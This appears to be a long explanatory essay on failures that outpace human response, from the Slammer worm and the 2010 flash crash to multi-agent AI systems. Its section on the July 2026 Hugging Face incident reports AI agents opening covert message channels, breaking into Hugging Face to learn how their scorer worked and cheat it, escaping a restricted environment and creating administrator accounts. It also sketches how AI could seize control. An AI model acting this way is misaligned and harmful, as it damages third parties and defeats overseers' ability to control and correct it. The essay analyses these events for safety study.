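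Congestion delayed the worm by several minutes, but its opponents needed far longer to respond. Many network operators began blocking its packets within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes this as a quick response, yet even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The operators were also lucky that Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. If the worm had travelled like ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than leaving it alone.

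Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but it disabled part of Bank of America's network of cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency-call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and it led airlines to cancel flights. Most of the disruption came from congestion, as infected machines filled the connections they shared with healthy ones. A shared cable was enough for a fault in database software to stop a cash machine, which few people would have guessed.

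### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Slammer was a single program acting on passive computers, whereas a financial market contains many different programs that respond to one another. On 6 May 2010, these responses contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices, now known as the flash crash. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation nearly five months later in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

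It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official sequence of events and analyses the trades of all 15,422 accounts that traded the contract that day. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives more times from the report.

| New York time | What happened |
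|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the exchange stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
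| 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the fall |

The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. That is normally a cautious way to sell, since heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But on that afternoon, much of the trading came from firms whose computers bought and resold within seconds. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the volume that these firms added made the program sell more aggressively. By a rough calculation, this positive feedback loop sustains itself if each contract the program sells leads to at least 11 contracts of trading in the following minute, since 9% of 11 is about one.

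In the 15 seconds before the halt, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves, trading 27,000 while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. These 16 accounts had little room to hold more. On the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues examined, the accounts' combined holdings never rose much above 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

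Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders didn't start the crash but made it worse, and they suggest why so few other buyers were waiting. When only about 100 contracts remain on offer at the best price, the fast traders buy them and immediately post new orders at the next price. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but bought 58% of the last 100 contracts before a price rise. The researchers infer that slower dealers therefore tend to lose money when the price moves and protect themselves by keeping smaller stocks, which would leave the market less able to absorb heavy selling. They couldn't measure what the practice costs slower dealers because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

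In the version of the paper that a journal later accepted, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues are more cautious about blame and report that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This makes the crash a clearer case of emergent behaviour. The fast traders apparently followed much the same rules on 6 May as on the three days before, and a very large seller was enough to produce a different result.

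The five-second pause came from a rule called stop logic. The exchange's computers automatically paused trading when waiting orders would have pushed the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about half a per cent, in either direction. Traders could still enter or withdraw orders during the pause, and an auction then set a single price at which trading restarted. The rule worked without anyone having to understand the crash, which no one could have done in five seconds.

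According to preliminary slides from SEC and CFTC (2010), the rebound began at the pause. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause while the price rose, so the recovery didn't depend on that selling coming to an end. That fits the idea that the pause gave buyers time to return together. But there was only one such pause that day, and the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it.

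The pause also applied to only one market. Traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, where prices kept dropping after the E-mini had begun to recover. The falling prices triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a certain level, and these sales pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Regulators later added trading halts for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes these as five-minute halts after a 10% price swing.

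American prosecutors added to the regulators' explanation in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he never meant to carry out. They said that he had contributed to the crash. Investigators had taken almost five years to find him, although the crash lasted only 36 minutes. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists doubt that his part in the crash was large.

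### Knight Capital's missing counter

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled share orders for other brokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight sent share orders to the market through eight servers, and shortly before that morning a technician had installed new software on seven of them but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

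When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which split each order into smaller ones. Originally, a counter stopped the function once the smaller orders added up to the full amount, which control theory calls negative feedback. Knight's programmers had removed this feedback in 2005 when they moved the counter to another part of the system, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

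Knight's staff quickly saw that something was wrong but couldn't tell what, which slowed their response. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alarms and people generally didn't read them.

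Knight is weaker evidence for the premise about interaction than the other two cases. A single faulty program did most of the damage, and it would also have lost money trading with slow humans. The episode lasted 45 minutes, which is a long time compared with Slammer or the hot-potato trading. Staff could have saved most of the money if they had had a switch that stopped all trading and permission to use it without knowing the cause.

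### Price swings that last less than a second

Large crashes are rare, but there may be many small ones that nobody notices. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast swings. They counted a swing if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

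Price swings shorter than about 0.65 to 1 second had a different statistical pattern from longer ones. Johnson and colleagues proposed that people are too slow to take part below roughly that threshold, so only machines are trading. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that his king is in trouble. They also suggested that a program that has to act within milliseconds has time for only simple calculations, which leaves few possible strategies, so many programs end up using the same one. When they all buy or sell together, the price jumps. If this is right, extreme speed makes a group of machines less varied, and so makes it less likely that some of them will take the other side of a trade.

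*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), by Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, had already given a more mundane explanation. It examined four especially turbulent months and traced most of the swings to a type of order, allowed by American rules, that can sweep through the offers on several exchanges at once. When few offers are waiting, a single large order of this kind can move a price ten times in a few milliseconds. This requires no chain reaction, and a person could have placed the order. The definition used by Johnson and colleagues can't distinguish one large order from many competing programs, so their count doesn't establish how often programs cause extreme price moves by reacting to one another. It does show that prices routinely move faster than people can follow, usually without consequences that anyone notices.

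### Brief, bounded and mostly reversible

Sceptics can reply that none of these failures came close to a catastrophe. Kirilenko and colleagues argue in the 2014 revision of their paper that flash crashes shake some traders' confidence for a while but probably do little to stop markets from allocating money and risk. The exchanges cancelled the 6 May trades made at the most extreme prices. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and installing the patch kept it out. Knight found new investors within days, though its existing shareholders paid heavily for the rescue and the firm soon merged with a competitor.

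Substantial evidence supports this reply. Trading programs have exchanged billions of shares a day for well over a decade, and outsiders remember only a few failures. The Slammer worm ran out of vulnerable machines and bandwidth, and the E-mini's fall stopped around the time of an automatic pause. A chain reaction among fast machines needs resources to continue, and in these cases the resources were limited or someone had built a barrier in advance. Fast interaction did produce effects at machine speed, as the third premise claims, but the effects did not go far before they stopped.

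But the limits were partly luck. Moore and colleagues pointed out that Slammer would have been far worse with a destructive payload. They also imagined a worm that went silent after ten minutes. People might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A designer could have avoided congestion by making the worm send fewer packets.

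Reversing the damage was also unusually easy. A share's ownership is an entry in a record, and an exchange can change the entry back. Restoring electricity is harder. On 14 August 2003 a cascade of failures in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut off power to about 50 million people. Most of the cascade took less than ten minutes, but some places waited up to four days for power. Wiener's warning about people who don't know when to turn a machine off applied to the operators at one of the power companies, who didn't know that their lines were in trouble because their alarm software had failed almost two hours before the cascade.

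Anyone would also expect to see a history of recoverable failures before the first unrecoverable one. That history is good evidence that fast systems with limits, spare capacity and reversible effects usually fail safely, but it is much weaker evidence about systems without those features.

### AI agents in the markets

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. In 2025 and 2026, financial authorities began to consider what would happen if firms handed more trading decisions to systems that learn. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee worried that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely.

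Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a related hypothetical scenario in a speech in February 2025. Agents told to maximise profit might coordinate to manipulate a market, and so feed bubbles and crashes, without anyone asking them to. Darius and colleagues described a similar hypothetical scenario in an electricity market, where trading agents follow one another's moves or keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

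The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the major economies, focused more on finding out what firms are doing. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption described authorities' efforts as still at an early stage and hampered by a lack of comparable data. The report gave particular attention to firms' dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee went further and called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed around AI.

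One experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI traders will herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a laboratory test previously given to people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what others have done, and chooses whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own hints than people had and followed the crowd less, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was profitable. But firms using the same model could still make the same mistake at the same time without copying one another.

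Language models are also slow for these markets. A model that reasons for 1,500 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 15 seconds, as long as the hot-potato phase of the flash crash. For now, an agent built on such a model is better suited to choosing strategies or adjusting the settings of faster programs than to making each trade. If many firms' agents drew the same conclusion from the same news, the resulting sale could build up over minutes or hours, giving people more time to act than they had in 2010, but it could also be much larger than 75,000 contracts.

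## How networks of AI agents communicate and act

Trading programs affect one another mainly through prices. Agents built on language models can also write to each other to report findings, ask for help or hand over a job. How much this helps, and how quickly, depends on the task and on how the group is organised.

### What a group can do that one agent cannot

A group can make many attempts at once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

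1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but among 700 agents there is about an even chance that at least one succeeds, provided their chances are independent. This calculation overstates the odds for copies of one model, because they tend to fail in the same way. For example, if the model lacks a fact that the solution requires, every copy lacks it.

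Parallel attempts become more valuable when agents share their results. An agent that writes a useful program can post it for every other agent to run a moment later, whereas a surgeon who invents a better technique has to teach it to each colleague over weeks or months. Copies of a model start with the same abilities, but each keeps its own record of the task it is working on, so one copy has to write down a finding before the others can use it.

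Agents can also divide a job. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes between growing a group by adding agents that work in parallel and growing it by giving agents more varied roles. The translation of Bun used both, with its small teams of writers and reviewers.

A group of agents can also outlast its members. An agent stops when it has used up its token budget, but if it leaves good notes, a successor can take over its work. Because the group can continue without it, an agent that is nearly out of tokens can try something that will probably ruin its own run, and the others can use whatever it learns.

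Larger groups of agents are harder to coordinate because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 28 pairs for eight agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system that was finished late, made this point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey written when most experiments used only a few agents, predicted that cooperation among AI agents would also get harder as groups grew and that misunderstandings would distort information as it passed between them.

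### Fredkin's link in bits

Fredkin's two machines, Sam and George, could avoid some of this trouble because they exchange so much information. By the rough count given earlier, people have said about 16 billion billion words in all of history. Good compression can reduce English text to about 10 bits a word, which makes the total about 1.6 × 10^20 bits. To send all of that in the two seconds the visitor might take to knock and ask the question, the link between the machines would have to carry nearly 10^20 bits a second, or half that if the visitor took four seconds.

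| | Bits per second | Shortfall against 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips | 4.6 × 10^15 | about 22,000 times |
| A fast data-centre network link (800 gigabits a second) | 8 × 10^11 | 125 million times |
| One agent writing 100 tokens a second | about 750 | about 130 million billion times |

Laying 125 million network links side by side is physically possible, but Sam would also have to compose the words. At the rates Epoch AI estimated for all of NVIDIA's newest chips combined, generating what Sam says while the visitor is knocking would take between 34 and 1,350 years.

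Unlike Fredkin's machines, agents that exchange text have far more bandwidth than they can use. One 800-gigabit link could carry the text of about a billion agents, each writing 100 tokens a second. Their communication is limited by the time they take to write messages, read them and work out which ones matter.

### When groups help and when they get in the way

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

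- In an independent group, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, a lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task as equals over several rounds.
- A hybrid group has a lead agent, but the others can also talk among themselves.

They tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every design had the same instructions, tools and total budget for reasoning, so no group could score higher just by doing more work. The table shows changes relative to the single agent, so the rise in financial analysis from 35% to 63% appears as +81%.

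| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% (centralised) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% (decentralised) |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% (decentralised) |
| Running a computer from the command line | 34% | −19% | +2% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% (hybrid) |
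| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% (hybrid) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget has to do these tasks one after another and covers each in less depth.

The Minecraft tasks show how dividing simple work among a group of agents can make it harder. To build a certain kind of wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, a check of the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, and everyone could already see the inventory. The group spent much of its budget on messages about this three-step task.

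Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied so much that this average is of little use for choosing a design. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the group. The formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting how well each will do. It explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates, but it picks the best design for 87% of the combinations held back to test it.

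Talking takes up a great deal of the effort. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44. The total number of turns grew roughly as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents. For larger groups, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, nearly 22 times as many as a single agent took. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven and then got worse.

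Groups help less when a single agent is already good at the task, and this result held up best under the statistical checks. When a single agent's success rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents tended to make performance worse. Better models might therefore make groups unnecessary for many of today's tasks, although people would presumably then give groups harder ones.

The study estimated that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures, drawn from the agents' working records, measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Groups whose agents checked one another's work made about 23% fewer factual errors but solved about the same share of tasks as single agents, presumably because the checking used up budget they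 needed for the task itself.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds a limit to how large a group of agents can grow and remain token-efficient. Agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of around eight, and each additional agent beyond that increased the number of tokens the others used. Tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality, so the group that finishes soonest or builds the best application could be larger or smaller than eight.

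The same caution applies to using Kim and colleagues' results in the speed argument. An equal budget is the right test of efficiency, but an operator in a hurry may not care about efficiency. If 100 agents waste 99% of their tokens but one quickly finds the answer, the operator may be satisfied, and an attacker using other people's computers certainly will be. The models in the main study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old, and companies have since trained models specifically to work together.

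Agents might eventually stop writing to each other in words. Kim and colleagues point out that turning reasoning into text and back sets a minimum cost and delay, which models could avoid by passing their internal numbers directly. DeepSeek R1, for example, represents each token internally as 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits per number and 100 tokens a second, two copies could exchange about 11 million bits a second, about 15,000 times as much as text carries. That would still be only about one nine-trillionth of the rate Fredkin imagined. Much of the data might also be useless to the receiving copy.

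### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a far larger group of agents formed without OpenAI, their developer, intending it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a collection of computer-security tasks, and each agent ran in its own isolated environment. Agents found a way to leave one another messages, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

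Two detailed accounts appeared in August: OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the SlowCorp comparison. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR states that, apart from cuts it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

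OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Some of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that scored them worked.

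The times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time. METR had to reconstruct some of them, so they may be slightly off.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings down a shared software store. OpenAI investigates, rebuilds the store and restarts the tests |
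| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts what becomes the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials that it found on the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent first obtains internal data from a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including leading coordinators, suddenly stop running |
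| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

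### How the agents worked together

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. The number of agents had doubled about every 31 minutes, which is close to the Code Red worm's doubling time of 37 minutes but more than 200 times as long as Slammer's. Growth then slowed, and only 23 more agents posted in the next three hours. Unlike a worm, the board couldn't copy itself to new machines, so each agent had to come across it, and many of the later arrivals were agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

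The agents exchanged very little data. They had to break each file into hundreds or thousands of short entries, and they posted about 1.1 million entries in five days. At roughly 200 characters an entry, which is typical of the examples METR printed, the whole group posted about 4,000 bits a second. A telephone modem of the late 1990s could carry more than ten times as much. These agents worked together over a very narrow channel, whereas Fredkin thought a wide one would make machines formidable together.

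The agents had more trouble reading messages than sending them. Less than a day after the board began, one agent noted that the list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, about as much text as two dozen novels. That agent set up a mailbox for replies, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, which apparently hadn't seen the first mailbox, had the same idea and told others how to use it, and the practice gradually spread. A group of people might have taken as long to agree on a filing system, but they probably wouldn't have been sending messages all night.

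The agent that founded the board also passed its work on to another agent. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer said it had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder posted a file of notes on what the agents had found and what they were still trying. The newcomer used these notes to set up several large projects, and on 9 July it sent around 20% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

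Findings spread through the group in the same way. At about 08:00 on 9 July the founder asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent searched for them and posted some nearly 26 hours later. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and a second agent repeated the result and posted its own version. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 joined in all. Some became coordinators and assigned the rest to separate lines of work.

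Agents sometimes agreed to run tests that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some of these experiments needed more than one agent, because the useful information appeared only after the agent that ran the test had shut down.

The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO and named an owner for each shared resource to avoid interfering with each other's work. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner then stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then posted its own copy. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned. Other attempts went badly. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, too little time for any of them to read the message and reply. By 13 July an agent had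 accidentally posted under another's name, and agents began to attach cryptographic signatures to important messages. At least one of them then seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The group also shared a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours, agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they didn't submit them because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so much of what hundreds of agents did over the following days was unnecessary even for cheating. Agents used the board effectively to spread discoveries they had tested, but they spread this belief just as readily, although they could not easily test it because the scorer ran only after they had finished.

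It is hard to establish how much the agents achieved by cooperating. METR judges that they reached several goals that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but it also warns that some of the coordination may have distracted them. One agent found both the credentials and the first way to get internal data, so a few capable members made the decisive discoveries. But that agent was looking for credentials because another agent had asked, and it used its results in an attack that grew much larger once other agents could build on them. Nobody has tested how the same agents would do at the same task if they could not communicate.

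It is also unclear how much other models would cooperate in this unplanned way. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cooperating through channels they weren't supposed to use.

METR's method adds some doubt about its findings. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, a person reading day and night would need nearly 39 years to read them all. AI agents could read them once in about 16 minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. METR therefore left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agents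 it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### The pace of the attack

In its quickest phase, the attack went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. That is fast, but skilled human intruders have also taken over company networks within hours.

A count of the agents' actions suggests a similar pace. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Six people each entering one command a minute around the clock could do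 slightly more than that, if they knew which commands to enter. The true pace was higher, because the count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover and omits much of the agents' thinking and their failed attempts elsewhere.

The stage before the break-in took most of the time, about 65 hours from the start of the main board to the first command on a Hugging Face machine. Agents spent some of that time waiting for people. On 10 July they asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it, but others heard nothing. This waiting is the *W* in *H*/*s* + *W*, and faster thinking would not have made the datasets' owners answer sooner.

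Even so, the agents were easily fast enough. They went from the first message on the main board to administrator access across clusters in a little over three days, while OpenAI took nearly 11 days to begin stopping the runs. The agents would still have finished first at a third of the speed. They therefore beat OpenAI's response time less because of a high speed-up factor than because they worked day and night in large numbers while nobody who understood the situation was watching.

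Hugging Face was much quicker, shutting the agents out on 13 July, about two days after the first command ran on one of its machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI did much of the detection and analysis.

Luck also helped limit the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR identified 11 leading coordinators of the attack, all of which had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply well before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. The group depended on its coordinators more than its size would suggest, and no one can say how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

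### Why OpenAI responded late

After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff quickly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The outage on 4 July gave them another chance. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store. The investigators took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. The security team repaired the store, and the tests started again on 7 July. Agents were leaving each other messages by the following afternoon.

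OpenAI's staff saw evidence of the board 11 days before the main one began but misjudged what it meant, so none of this was a failure of human reaction speed. The problem also differs from the one Wiener worried about, in which information arrives too late. Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI started new runs in July and the habit of cooperating came from training. Someone would also have had to conclude that the next run was likely to do the same.

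Another reason the last stage was slow is that each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but not by whom. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after investigating its own alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

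Speed did matter on 19 July, however, when the alert concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, a reasonable time for investigating an unfamiliar alarm on a Sunday. In those hours, agents escaped from a restricted environment to the machine running it, reached further into OpenAI's infrastructure and created a new administrator account. A response within a few minutes might have prevented most of this.

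OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It later attributed the incident to misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers didn't want. This distinction affected who handled the early signs. A security team can reasonably consider the matter closed after fixing a software flaw, but the agents that found the flaw will look for another one.

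In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to break into several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. It has also conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its new procedures are meant to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must report to their superiors and who has the authority to stop a run.

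## How speed could turn a failure into a catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved faster than OpenAI did, but a break-in at one company is not a catastrophe. To become one, a fast failure also has to do enormous harm that people cannot soon undo. Writers on AI and automation describe four main routes to that result:

- Attacks or faults spread through power, payment and communication systems before operators can isolate them.
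- Opposing military systems react to each other and escalate before leaders can intervene.
- One AI system, or a cooperating group, gains control before people can organise against it.
- Technology changes faster than laws and institutions can follow, although no single event is fast.

### The speed each route needs

A chain of events is over before people respond if *H*/*s* + *W* is less than *R*. Rearranging this gives the speed-up that the chain needs:

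*s* > *H* / (*R* − *W*)

This works only if the waiting time, *W*, is shorter than the response time, *R*. The table applies the formula to an invented example of each of the first three routes, and Amdahl's law to the last route.

| Route | Thinking, at human speed | Waiting | Response time | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading infrastructure failure | 20 steps of 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour | about 4 |
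| Military escalation | 12 moves of 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 |
| Gaining control | 100 years | 6 months | 1 year | 200 |
| Technology outrunning institutions | 91% of research time | 9% of research time | years to decades | about 100, for progress 10 times faster |

The infrastructure and military examples require only software that works faster than people respond, and some of that software doesn't need to reason. The Slammer worm followed one fixed rule, and a missile-defence system can fire when a radar track meets a list of criteria. Even the century of planning requires a speedup of only 200 times. GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest service produces text 225 times as fast as people speak, although producing tokens that fast doesn't mean planning well that fast.

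These inputs are open to dispute, but it's hard to find plausible ones that require a billionfold speed-up. If operators could isolate the infrastructure failure in ten minutes instead of an hour, the required speed-up would rise from a factor of about 4 to about 40. If they could do it in five minutes, waiting alone would use up the time and no speed-up would be enough. Against people who respond in ten minutes, a billionfold speed-up would be necessary only if a plan contained about 19,000 years of consecutive thinking and almost no waiting.

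### Failures that spread through infrastructure

The infrastructure route has four steps:

1. An attacker or a fault gets into software that many essential services use.
2. It takes effect across those services before operators can isolate them.
3. Services that depend on one another, such as electricity, payments and telephones, fail together.
4. Repairs take so long that people run out of water, food or medicine.

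Steps 1 and 2 have already happened without AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019), it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It also spread to companies around the world, and American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

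Step 4 is the weakest, because people have so far restored essential services before a shortage became a disaster. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, technicians drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. Power companies, banks and telephone networks also use different equipment from one another, so an attack that works on one may fail on another.

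This variety protects people only if the systems are independent. Suppose ten regions each have a 5% chance of losing power in some crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten regions use one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that its next update will disable every customer, the chance of losing all ten is at least 1%. Backups can share a weakness in the same way. Maersk had dozens of copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, and the NotPetya malware destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect.

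AI could create more of these shared weaknesses. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, points out that otherwise unconnected organisations may rely on the same models, data sources and update channels. A map of the physical links between a power grid and a water company would not show this dependence.

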